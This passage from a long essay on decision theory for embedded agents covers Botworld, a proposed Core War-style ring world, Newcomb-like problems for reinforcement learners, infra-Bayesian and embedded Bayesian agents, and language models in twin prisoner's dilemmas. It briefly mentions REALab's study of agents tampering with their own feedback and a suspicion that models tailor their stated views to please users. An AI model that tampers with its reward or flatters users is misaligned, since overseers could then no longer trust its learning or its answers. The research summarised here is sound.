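4. It writes a description of what just happened in the cell into each robot's input register. A robot that inspected another also receives the contents of that robot's memory.
5. It runs each surviving robot's program for a fixed number of ticks, which depends on the speed of the processor. The program should leave the next command in the output register.

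Robots can build others from spare parts and load them with any program, so a player who starts with one robot may end with many or none. Each player therefore has a home square, and the player's score is the value of everything that the robots there are carrying when the game ends.

The 5-and-10 problem would fit into a single cell. We could give a robot a choice of two pieces of cargo and make it strong enough to lift only one. It could read its own code, because nothing in Soares's program prevents a robot from inspecting itself. But it could not see which piece was worth more, because its input describes cargo only by type and weight. The values appear only in the settings the simulator uses to compute the score. The programmer would have to give the robot the payoffs, or let it play repeatedly with a reward signal. lemonhope's ring is better in this respect, because money is part of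 the world and JIM detects it.

*Exploring Botworld*, which accompanied version 1.1, describes a ready-made prisoner's dilemma. Two robots start in their own home squares, each with an item worth $1 to its own player and $2 to the other. The game lasts one step, in which each robot either moves to the other's square or stays. If both move, each player gets $2, and if both stay, each gets $1. If only one moves, its player gets nothing and the other gets $3. Each payoff is 1 more than in the earlier twin dilemma.

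Giving both robots the same memory makes this a twin dilemma. The robots would not know that they were twins, though, because a robot can inspect only what is in its own cell, and inspection takes a step. A longer game could start them in one cell and let them inspect each other before they separate. But each robot's input includes its position in the list of robots in the cell, so identical programs would receive slightly different inputs. This brings back the question of whether an agent that decides for "player 1" also decides for "player 2".

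Botworld keeps a boundary between each robot and the rest of the world. Other robots can break through it by reading or destroying the robot, but Botworld leaves out subtler leaks. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* describes a game in which a robot called Rob can cooperate with Omega or exploit it, but must do a long calculation to find out how to exploit it. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. If Rob exploits a cooperating Omega, Rob gets 3 and Omega gets 0. Omega cannot read Rob's code, but it defects if it feels Rob's computer warming up, so Rob should avoid thinking too hard. Botworld would need extra rules for this game because its processors give off no heat. A world program that uses only what A() returns cannot express the game either, because the payoff depends on how much work A() did.

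### Putting the predictor inside the world

The transparent Newcomb problem is much harder to build than the other two. lemonhope's sketch of Omega on the ring runs roughly as follows:

1. Search the memory for the agent.
2. Make a copy of it nearby and surround the copy with walls.
3. Add some code to the end of the copy that returns the instruction pointer to Omega.
4. Run the copy.
5. If the copy took one box, remove the walls around the million dollars.
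6. Start the real agent.

lemonhope was unsure how to do the last step, and the sketch also differs from the usual problem. It gives the agent access to one of two boxes, one with $1,000,000 and the other with nothing. There is no visible $1,000 to leave behind, so an agent that reaches the million has nothing left to decide. A faithful version would need a second pile of money that the agent can reach and is supposed to refuse.

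lemonhope points out that nothing can perfectly simulate a world that contains it, because the simulator is always smaller than the world. This limit applies to Omega, but it doesn't rule out predicting one small agent. The agent's choice depends on what it observes, though, so to learn what the agent would do on seeing the million, Omega has to put a copy of the agent in a scene that includes the million and probably a likeness of Omega.

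Nobody can create money, which makes this difficult. If Omega shows the copy the real million, the copy might collect it, and if Omega shows it a fake, the copy can use JIM to find out. An agent could then take one box when the money is fake and both when it is real, and collect $1,001,000, the payoff that no policy can earn from a perfect predictor. This is impossible in the world program, because A(full) is the same call whether the predictor makes it or the agent really faces the box.

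The copy may also run forever. No general method can tell in advance whether a program will stop, and in lemonhope's sketch Omega hands its own instruction pointer to the copy. If the copy loops, Omega never gets the pointer back. If the copy jumps out of its enclosure, it takes the pointer with it, which is how one program beats another in Core War. lemonhope wanted Omega to run the agent safely but admitted, "I have no idea about this part." A safer Omega would keep its pointer and simulate the copy's instructions one at a time, checking each address and stopping after a set number. This takes several real instructions for each simulated one, so Omega would need a head start, and lemonhope suggests giving it ten turns before the agent gets one.

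Botworld handles endless loops better. A robot's program pauses when its ticks run out and resumes in the next step, so a loop never stalls the world. A robot can try to predict another by inspecting it and simulating a limited number of ticks, and the designer can make this feasible by giving the predictor a faster processor and larger registers. Botworld cuts off the end of any input that doesn't fit in the input register, and the inspection result comes last, so a predictor whose register is too small would receive only part of the agent's code.

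Omega also needs protection from the agent, but the agent must still be able to understand it. lemonhope considers read-only memory, or a limit of about 100 slots on the length of a jump, which would let Omega build a wall too thick to cross. Robots in Botworld can carry shields. According to Soares's code for the first version, each shield blocks one attempt to destroy its owner, but it also blocks an attempt to inspect it. A well-shielded predictor is therefore safe but hard to inspect, which is a problem if the agent is supposed to work out the predictor's rule for itself.

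lemonhope's remaining suggestions are to put Omega outside the world or simply to declare that interfering with it is against the spirit of the game. Either would work, but then the predictor is no longer something the agent has to deal with as part of its world, and the ring offers little that U() does not.

Embedding the predictor makes the problem cleaner in one respect, because nobody can then build the circular version of the transparent Newcomb problem, in which the box is full if and only if the agent actually goes on to take one box. Inspecting a robot in Botworld returns the current contents of its memory, not its future actions, and a predictor on the ring has to finish its forecast before it can act on it.

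### Omega reads eight registers

Botworld's own game with a predictor, the Precommitment game, avoids simulation. *Failures of an embodied AIXI* describes it in detail. Rob starts at home with cargo worth $1. Omega waits in the next cell with cargo worth $100 and enough shields to survive the game's five steps. Omega will drop its cargo on the third step if it is sure that Rob will drop the $1 cargo at the same time. Rob can then pick up the $100 cargo on the fourth step and carry it home on the fifth.

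Rob's memory may be enormous, so Omega checks only the first eight registers. They must be laid out in a particular way that guarantees Rob will drop its cargo and then do nothing else that turn. With this check, Omega never approves a robot that would keep its cargo, but it rejects many that would have dropped it.

Rob gets $1 if it stays at home and $100 if it trades. It would get $101 if it could keep its own cargo and also take Omega's. These payoffs resemble Newcomb's, with $100 in place of the million and $1 in place of the thousand. But a robot that passes the check has already bound itself, so it has no decision left to make. CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves if they could, as in the transparent Newcomb problem. The game therefore tests whether an agent can rewrite its own memory, and provides little evidence about whether an agent that has not bound itself should leave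 the smaller prize.

The post uses it to show a failure of AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. If AIXItl runs on Rob's memory, it chooses only what goes into the output register. It can issue the command to drop the cargo, but it cannot arrange the other registers to satisfy Omega, so it never gets the $100, however long it trains.

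To get round this, a commenter proposed running AIXItl inside a larger program that treats each of AIXItl's outputs as a new program for the robot, runs that program, and then restores AIXItl from a backup. The post had already discussed connecting AIXItl's output to its own code. According to the post, the result would no longer be AIXItl, and nobody could say whether it would keep a working model of the world. Another commenter expected a learning agent of this kind to wreck itself long before it found the right arrangement. Someone who knew Omega's rule wrote the short program that does win the game, and it follows a fixed list of moves. It is the kind of agent lemonhope wanted to exclude, one that passes a single test because its designer knew the answer.

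### Where the agent starts

Marking the agent's starting place may solve the hardest part of the problem for it. An agent on the ring knows where its code is because its pointer is there. An agent that knows which part of the world is its own act has little trouble choosing the $10, as the causal repair of the 5-and-10 agent showed.

lemonhope raises this worry and replies that the designer could pause the agent while other programs copy and use its code. When the agent starts, it has to work out what has happened. This is a fair answer for the twin dilemma and the transparent Newcomb problem, where the mark shows the agent one instance of itself and it must find the others. It does not help with the 5-and-10 problem, which has only one instance.

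Scoring raises the same question about boundaries. If the agent writes a successor somewhere else on the ring, it is unclear who should get credit for the money the successor collects. A commenter objected that counting each agent's dollars requires a built-in idea of where the agent ends. Alternatives suggested in the discussion included having agents paint the money in their own colour and counting the painted slots at the end. Botworld's home squares work in much the same way, since the score depends on what arrives there, regardless of which robot brought it.

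The designer, too, remains outside the world. lemonhope accepts this, reasoning that designers cannot interfere once the run starts and that whatever they know must be in the agent's code. The simulator was meant to be fast enough for an automatic search through possible agents, and lemonhope thought the most likely failure was that this search would find agents that score well but that nobody can understand.

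### What people have built since

Nobody appears to have built lemonhope's ring. Two years later, Miles still listed a similar idea as future work, in which agents would be regions of code on a virtual machine like Core War's. Botworld does run, but *Exploring Botworld* states that its makers had no plans to make it more than an explanatory tool.

Later platforms mostly study other aspects of embedded agency. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform for learning agents that can tamper with the feedback they are supposed to learn from. Pepper's *Environments for Empirical Embedded Agency Research @ IC Workshop* proposes a game in which agents succeed by revealing their internal states to their opponents. This game would include agents that read each other, but it is only a proposal.

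Miles's own framework comes closest to the three dilemmas. It extends the standard model of reinforcement learning so that the environment can change an agent's sensors, its available actions and even its learning algorithm. A sensor can also read another agent's algorithm. In one of his three working environments, drinking whisky makes the agent act at random most of the time from then on. The agent tests the whisky on a copy of itself, watches how much reward the copy earns, and usually decides not to drink.

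Miles describes Parfit's hitchhiker in this framework but did not program it. The driver has a sensor that reads the hitchhiker's algorithm and reports, with 98% accuracy, whether she will pay. Rescue is worth 1,000,000 to her and payment costs her 20. Her expected payoff is 0.98 × 999,980, or about 980,000, if she will pay, and 0.02 × 1,000,000, or 20,000, if she will refuse. Miles concludes that she should pay.

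To keep the example simple, he has the driver and the hitchhiker act at the same moment. This removes the feature that separates the transparent Newcomb problem from the original, although he says that it loses no information. In Parfit's story, the hitchhiker decides whether to pay after she has reached the city, so an EDT agent would refuse. The same agent would pay in the simplified version, because she decides before she knows whether the driver will take her.

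The sensor also avoids the difficulties that lemonhope ran into, because it is part of the environment's rules and doesn't depend on the driver's computing power. It needs no memory and cannot get stuck in a loop. But a designer could give two agents sensors that each report the other's reading, and then neither reading would have a definite value. Miles suggests limiting the computing resources that sensors can use, which would bring back some of the constraints on a predictor that is in the same world as the agent.

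## Learning agents in environments that respond to their policy

Most of the agents discussed so far have known the text of their world program. A reinforcement learner starts without it and has to learn from rewards which acts work best. Researchers usually model its world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of acts, a rule T(s, a) that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a rule R(s, a, s′) that gives the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by act a. A discount factor makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy affects an MDP only through the acts it selects.

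This leaves no natural way to describe the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each twin independently cooperates with probability p. With the payoffs of the earlier twin dilemma, cooperating earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1 on average, and defecting earns 2p. An MDP needs a fixed average reward for each act, but these rewards change with p, which the agent's policy determines. The same happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor reads the agent's choice probabilities.

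*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) points out that an MDP can model a predictor that forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy. Similarly, if the twins always act alike, cooperating has a fixed reward of 1 and defecting 0, so a reinforcement learner would cooperate. But this MDP would look the same if the agent's act caused its twin to cooperate, so it leaves out what CDT and EDT disagree about. The transparent Newcomb problem doesn't fit an MDP even with such a predictor, because the probability of seeing the million depends on what the agent would do after seeing it.

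### Planning with a hidden state

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) was an early attempt to go beyond this model. Everitt, Leike and Hutter place the agent in an environment with a hidden state, such as a predictor's forecast, which holds information about the agent that the agent lacks. The hidden state can influence both the agent's acts and its observations, so each act is evidence about the hidden state as well as a way to change the world.

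An agent that acts many times can follow EDT in two ways. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence. A policy-evidential agent also treats its future policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one sequential version, because intervening on a whole plan provides no more evidence than intervening on the next act.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay 4 for a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, or risk an illness that costs 10. Later it may meet a kitten. A policy-evidential agent notes at the start that it would not pet a kitten, takes this as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor.

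In another example, the agent can look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, for the same reason that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold in the transparent Newcomb problem.

An agent that has to look before choosing faces much the same problem as in transparent Newcomb. Everitt and colleagues require each step of a plan to be the best choice when the agent reaches it. An agent that sees the million does better by taking both boxes, so a policy-evidential agent cannot adopt the policy of leaving the $1,000 behind, even though that policy is evidence that the million is present.

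Their agents receive this model of the world in advance instead of learning it, including probabilities for their own acts, so they only have to plan.

### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues studied agents that have to learn. They changed the MDP so that transitions T(s, a, π) and rewards R(s, a, s′, π) depend on the policy π as well as on the act, and called the result a Newcomblike decision process. In one of their examples, a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days may find that careful driving prevents accidents and adds little travel time. Once other drivers learn that such cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, and careful driving becomes much slower.

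Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The opaque box contains 10 when filled, and the visible box always contains 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy's average payoff is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5), which simplifies to 5 + 5p.

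| Probability of taking one box | Average reward for one box | Average reward for both boxes | Average reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is in the top row. A value-based learner estimates the value of each act, moves the estimate towards each reward it receives, and mostly performs the act with the highest estimate. In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the learner takes both boxes more and more often and ends up in the bottom row with half of what it could have earned.

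A policy is ratifiable if every act the agent takes under it is a best response to the environment that the policy brings about. Bell and colleagues prove that any learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it increasingly favours the acts it values most and its estimates become accurate when its policy settles down. If it settled on any other policy, its estimates would eventually show that some act was better than one it was taking, and it would change its policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

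In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its policy alone. In the twin dilemma, the only such policy is to defect, because by the formulas above defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. However, the policy as a whole earns p, so the agent would do best by always cooperating (p = 1).

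The learner compares the average rewards that follow each act, without modelling causation. Cooperating has the higher average if its twin matches every act, including the exploratory ones, but defecting does if the twin shares only its policy and makes separate random draws. The same algorithm can therefore look like an EDT agent in one experiment and a CDT agent in another.

The transparent Newcomb problem fits this framework with three states, "start", "full" and "empty". The world moves from "start" to "full" with probability p, where p is the probability that the agent would take one box on seeing the million. In "full", taking both boxes earns $1,000 more whatever p is, so a value-based learner that keeps visiting this state can settle only on taking both. The million then almost never appears. A learner that always took one box in "full" would earn $1,000,000 every time.

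To run such an environment, a designer has to find out what the agent would do in a state it may not be in. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, propose a similar query for video games. While training a guard, the environment also runs the guard's policy on a copy of the scene without the player, and penalises the guard if its action there differs. The query must not disturb the agent. If the policy uses a shared random-number generator, the first call changes the generator's state, and the second may give a different answer for that reason alone. Alexander and Pedersen suspect that existing learners would struggle to learn the rule behind the penalty, because they never compute what they would have done in other circumstances. They suggest including the query's result in the agent's observations.

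### Problems in which learning does not settle

Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists if transitions and rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Their first example is Death in Damascus, a puzzle from Gibbard and Harper. Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and will wait for you there. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you get 10 if you avoid Death and 0 if you don't.

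Let d be the probability that you stay, and suppose Death goes to Damascus with the same probability. Staying earns 10(1 − d) on average and fleeing earns 10d. These are equal only at d = 1/2, so that is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, earning 5 on average.

An epsilon-greedy learner, which takes its favourite act except when it occasionally explores, can never settle on this policy because it always chooses one city with high probability. If it explores 1% of the time, it earns 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2 a day. Even if it switches favourites often enough to spend half its days in each city, Death predicts its current favourite and usually finds it. To earn 5 a day, it would have to randomise evenly between the cities every day.

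A softmax learner does randomise, giving higher probabilities to acts with higher estimated value. It gradually lowers its temperature, the setting that determines how random its choices are. Bell and colleagues tested this learner on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. The learner reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough.

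In other problems, slower cooling doesn't help. Bell and colleagues constructed one with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Near that policy, the rewards push the learner away from it, and Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles on a policy.

They conjecture that the same happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays with the agent's own probabilities. Wins and losses are then equally likely, so a policy's expected payoff is −9 times its probability of winning. An agent that always plays rock always draws, which gives the best possible expected payoff, 0. But a learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper wins, switches to paper, and then finds that scissors wins. In five simulated runs, an epsilon-greedy learner cycled through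 the three moves more and more slowly. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three equally often, which has an expected payoff of −3 a round.

Even if a learner settles on a policy, that policy may be poor. Consider a coordination game where both players get 2 for choosing A together, 1 for choosing B together and 0 otherwise. An agent that plays against its own policy has three ratifiable policies: always choosing A, which earns 2; always choosing B, which earns 1; and choosing A with probability 1/3, which earns an average of only 2/3.

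These results concern learners that assign values to acts. Bell and colleagues note that a learner could instead estimate the value of each policy directly. In principle this avoids the problem, since one-boxing clearly has the higher value in the last column of the Newcomb table, but it is unclear how practical such learning would be.

### The infra-Bayesian agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that does compare whole policies (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent follows infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about the world a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also keep a set of hypotheses without giving them probabilities. It scores each policy by its expected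 reward under the worst hypothesis in the set, then chooses the policy with the highest score.

One test had two slot machines. The agent knew only that the first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities could change at every step, perhaps because of an adversary. The agent always chose the second machine because its worst case was better (0.4 rather than 0.3), and would do so even after a long run of better results from the first.

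Such caution can help or hurt. In another test, the better of two machines was sometimes a trap that could lose the agent 1,000. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knew the true world. When 99% of worlds had a trap, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure there was no trap. When only 1% of worlds had a trap and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median regret was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6.

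They also gave the agent Newcomb's problem with these payoffs:

| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 11 | 1 |

The predictor has accuracy α, between 0.5 and 1. It reads the probability p with which the agent's policy takes one box, and forecasts one box with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

If α = 1, this is just p. If α = 0.5, it is one half whatever the policy is.

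The agent gets 10 whenever the predictor forecasts one box, plus 1 whenever it takes both. Its expected reward is therefore

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

If 20α − 11 is positive, the reward rises with p and the agent should always take one box. If 20α − 11 is negative, the agent should always take both. At the threshold, α = 0.55, every policy earns 5.5. With a predictor that is 90% accurate, always taking one box earns 9 and always taking both earns 2.

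In simulations, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold. This confirms that the program works, but the agent had nothing to learn, because Aryal and colleagues gave it all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. With the problem fully specified, a worst-case rule has no rival hypotheses to choose from, so the score is just the expected reward. The agent took one box because it compared policies, and any agent that maximised the same formula would have too. Lewis's rule gives the same threshold for EDT, since the smaller prize is a tenth of the larger and (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55.

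Aryal and colleagues write that their agent takes one box for the correct reason, whereas EDT does so without accurately modelling the causal structure. Their experiment cannot support this comparison, because both theories recommend the same choices in it.

The agent also faced only the ordinary Newcomb problem, in which it sees nothing relevant before choosing. Infra-Bayesianism has a feature that might matter when the boxes are transparent. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps their value as a fixed amount in its calculations, so that its later choices agree with the plan it would have made beforehand. This resembles updateless choice, but the experiment did not test this feature on a predictor.

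### Agents that predict themselves

Unlike the infra-Bayesian agent, the embedded Bayesian agents of Meulemans and colleagues don't need to know how others respond to their policy. Each of their hypotheses describes a universe that includes the agent, so the agent updates on its own acts as well as its observations. Its act can therefore be evidence about what another agent is doing at the same moment. The agents follow the action-evidential version of EDT, which Meulemans and colleagues chose partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current AI models also predict acts and observations together.

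Their main example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two such agents. Each payoff is 1 more than in the earlier twin dilemma, and neither agent cares about future rounds, so the threat of retaliation doesn't affect their choices. The agents are identical but don't know it. Each initially assigns probability c to the other being an exact copy, and probability 1 − c to the other's policy being drawn independently from the same pool of deterministic policies.

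Suppose both have defected for k rounds, and let m be the probability that a policy from the pool would defect that many times in a row. If the other player is a copy, a single draw explains both players' behaviour, which has probability m. If not, it takes two draws, with probability m². By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other is a copy is now

c / (c + (1 − c)m).

The agent loses 1 by cooperating, and gains 2 if the other player cooperates because it is a copy. It therefore cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy. If c is 0.1, this happens when m falls below 1/9. The two agents have the same beliefs and the same code, so they start cooperating in the same round and continue from then on.

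This outcome depends on the initial beliefs. If policies that always defect against a defector make up more than 1/9 of the pool, m never falls low enough and both agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that c should be large on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents.

If such an agent mistook an unconditional defector for a copy, it would lose a point only once, because their different moves would prove that the other player was not a copy.

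Meulemans and colleagues call the result a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Their agents approach such an equilibrium if their initial beliefs give some weight to the true universe. This condition is demanding because the true universe contains the agent, whose behaviour depends on its beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues meet it only for idealised agents with a very wide range of hypotheses.

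Cooperation alone does not show that an agent reasons this way. In one variant, an agent that treats itself as separate from its environment also learns to cooperate, because it comes to believe that the environment copies its actions. It wrongly thinks that cooperating causes the other player to cooperate, but it never observes anything that would correct this belief.

### Acts that the agent will not perform

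Everitt and colleagues avoid EDT's division by zero by requiring the agent's model to give every act a positive probability. They accept that the model will therefore not match the agent's actual policy, which is deterministic.

Bell and colleagues avoid the problem by defining transitions and rewards even for acts the policy never takes. The result of taking the other bill is then well defined, but the learner still has to discover it. For example, a learner that initially values the $10 bill at 0 and never explores takes the $5 forever. Bell and colleagues call such a policy weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts it takes are equally good. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, including always taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Exploration corrects the mistake about the $10 bill, but it also leads the one-boxer to take both boxes.

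The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to explore, because its designers have told it what every policy would earn.

Meulemans and colleagues have the most difficulty here, because their agents' beliefs can converge to certainty about their own acts. They define the probabilities conditional on acts an agent is certain it won't take as the limit of a sequence of beliefs that are not quite certain. Suppose the agent believes that both twins cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, where ε shrinks towards zero. If the agent defects, its twin defects too, so cooperating is best. Now suppose instead that ε is the probability that the agent defects and its twin cooperates. The twin then cooperates whatever the agent does, so defecting is best.

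Both series end in certainty that the twins cooperate, so the agent cannot tell from its observations which is right. For their embedded equilibrium, Meulemans and colleagues add a shared assumption about how the agents' policies depend on each other. If the assumption is that twins always match, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. This assumption plays the same role as the logical graph in FDT, and it still needs justification.

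Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, in their general setting, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some set of beliefs. An agent may believe that any departure from its policy would be disastrous, and so never test that belief. For example, always taking the $5 is an equilibrium for an agent that believes taking the $10 would yield nothing. They conclude that such agents need to explore, and that a Bayesian agent's ordinary incentive to explore is often too weak to overcome such a belief.

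### Which dilemmas each framework can state

All of these frameworks can represent the payoffs of the 5-and-10 problem, which require only a one-state MDP. But none of them models an agent that deduces its own action from its source code, so spurious proofs cannot arise.

| Framework | Twin prisoner's dilemma | Transparent Newcomb problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | Only if the twins' acts always match, which hides the dispute | No |
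| Sequential EDT and CDT | Yes, with the twins' shared code as the hidden state | Yes, and all three versions take both boxes |
| Newcomblike decision process | Yes, and value-based learners can settle only on defecting | Yes, and value-based learners that keep seeing the million can settle only on taking both boxes |
| Infra-Bayesian agent of 2026 | Yes, if the designer supplies the payoffs and the twin's rule | No, because it observes nothing before choosing |
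| Embedded Bayesian agents | Yes, and they cooperate if they are sure enough that they face a copy | Yes, but they take both boxes because they condition on what they see |

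## Language models in the twin prisoner's dilemma

Language models can face the twin prisoner's dilemma almost literally. A company can run thousands of instances of one model at once, all with the same weights. Any two that receive the same prompt are much like the two runs of A() in the world program.

Two instances of the same language model with the same prompt are not perfect twins, because the model usually picks each word at random from a probability distribution. Both have the same probability of cooperating, but each makes its own random draws. If that probability is 50%, they choose differently half the time.

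### Twins that share a probability

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (RL is reinforcement learning) works out when an EDT agent cooperates, using the same payoffs as the earlier twin dilemma. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the twin's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2. An EDT agent therefore cooperates if the probability it assigns to its twin cooperating is more than 1/2 higher given that it cooperates than given that it defects. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 3/4, since a twin that matches the agent with probability 3/4 cooperates with probability 3/4 if the agent does and 1/4 if it doesn't, a difference of 1/2.

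Let q be the probability of cooperating that both instances share. What EDT recommends depends on what the agent believes about q before it chooses:

| Belief about q | Chance that the twin cooperates if the agent cooperates | Chance that the twin cooperates if the agent defects | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | defect |
| Any value from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 2/3 | 1/3 | defect |
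| Values near 0 and 1 more likely (the Jeffreys prior) | 3/4 | 1/4 | indifferent |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0 | cooperate |

An agent that knows q exactly learns nothing about its twin from its own choice, so it defects, as a CDT agent would. A model probably can't find q by introspection, just as people don't know how often they play paper in rock-paper-scissors. But someone could run the model a thousand times and tell it the result, and if the model followed EDT, this true information would make it defect.

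It is therefore hard to tell from a model's choice which theory it follows, if any. A model that defects may be following EDT with a good estimate of q, and a model may cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's payoff.

### Solving a dilemma on paper

Three things about a model are easy to confuse: whether it can work out what a decision theory recommends in a described case, whether it states a preference for one theory, and whether it cooperates or defects when a copy's actual choice affects the result.

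Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors published a set of decision theory questions in 2024, now called DTBench (short for Decision Theory Benchmark). According to Epoch AI, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 test capability and have objectively correct answers. The other 130 test attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and have no correct answer.

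Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the capability questions right, compared with the 40% expected from random guessing. They believe a perfect score is possible or very nearly so, but even that would leave later models little room to improve.

The best models can therefore reason correctly about copies and predictors that a question describes. But like the agent that receives the text of U(), they don't have to discover that a copy or predictor exists.

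### Stating a view

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both named FDT in 100 out of 100 answers when asked which decision theory was correct. Fable often added that it favoured the family of theories that FDT belongs to. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports that the major models take one box in Newcomb's problem. Professional philosophers lean towards taking both boxes, which the largest group, about 39%, favoured in a 2020 survey.

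The models may give these answers because they are right, but there are other explanations. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* suggests that the people who rate answers during training may prefer one-boxing because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative. A commenter on the Kimi experiment suspected that models tailor their answers to what the user probably wants to hear. FDT is a niche topic, and most people who bring it up favor it. Unanimous answers to one wording of a question are weak evidence of a stable view, because a different context might produce a different answer.

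More capable models also tend to give answers that favour EDT over CDT. Oesterheld and his co-authors first found this pattern, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* quotes a similar finding from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in its alignment assessment.

DTBench classifies attitudes only by whether they agree with EDT, CDT, both or neither. In most of its questions, a model that prefers FDT would give the same answer as one that prefers EDT, so a high "EDT" score doesn't show which of the two it prefers. One of the benchmark's developers said they want to add updatelessness, the feature that separates FDT from EDT in the transparent Newcomb problem, but it is not a priority.

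Some questions also measure something other than agreement with a theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives the example of a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a training program will make an agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say the same. Including such questions probably makes the model look less favourable to EDT than it is.

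### Training Kimi K2.6 against its own copies

The Kimi experiment tested whether a model's actions and its stated views are connected. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to play the twin dilemma, then asked it about decision theory.

They wrote 32 prompts, each setting up a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the other player was a second copy of Kimi reading the same text. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin". In one, two vendors selling the same goods at a one-day fair must each either keep the standard price or slash it.

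Kimi still identified the dilemma. In a sample answer from the first training step, it alternated between the dominance argument and the argument that identical instances would choose alike. It raised the possibility that different random seeds might make the other vendor independent, but concluded that the prompt implied identical output and held its price.

In each of 70 training steps, Kimi produced 16 answers to every prompt. An answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Training then made answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

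Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, while a defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors:

- Cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 = −1/15.
- Defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 = 16/15.

The group's average is 1/2, so training makes defection more likely. With these payoffs, defectors score 17/15 more than cooperators in every mixed group.

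Yet the group does better with more cooperators. If k of the 16 answers are to cooperate, the average payoff is k/16, so it rises from 0 if all defect to 1 if all cooperate. Changing one answer from cooperate to defect would raise its payoff by 1 but lower the other 15 payoffs by 2/15 each, a total of 2.

A group in which every answer cooperates is not stable either. Every answer scores 1, so training doesn't reinforce any answer over the others. If one answer then defects by chance, it scores 2 while the others drop to 13/15, and training makes defection more likely.

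Some readers thought this came from comparing each answer with its own group, which rewards a model for beating its peers. The researchers replied that the comparison mainly reduces noise. If Kimi cooperates 90% of the time and the group is large, a cooperating answer scores 0.8 on average and a defecting one scores 1.8, so training on the raw scores would also favour defection.

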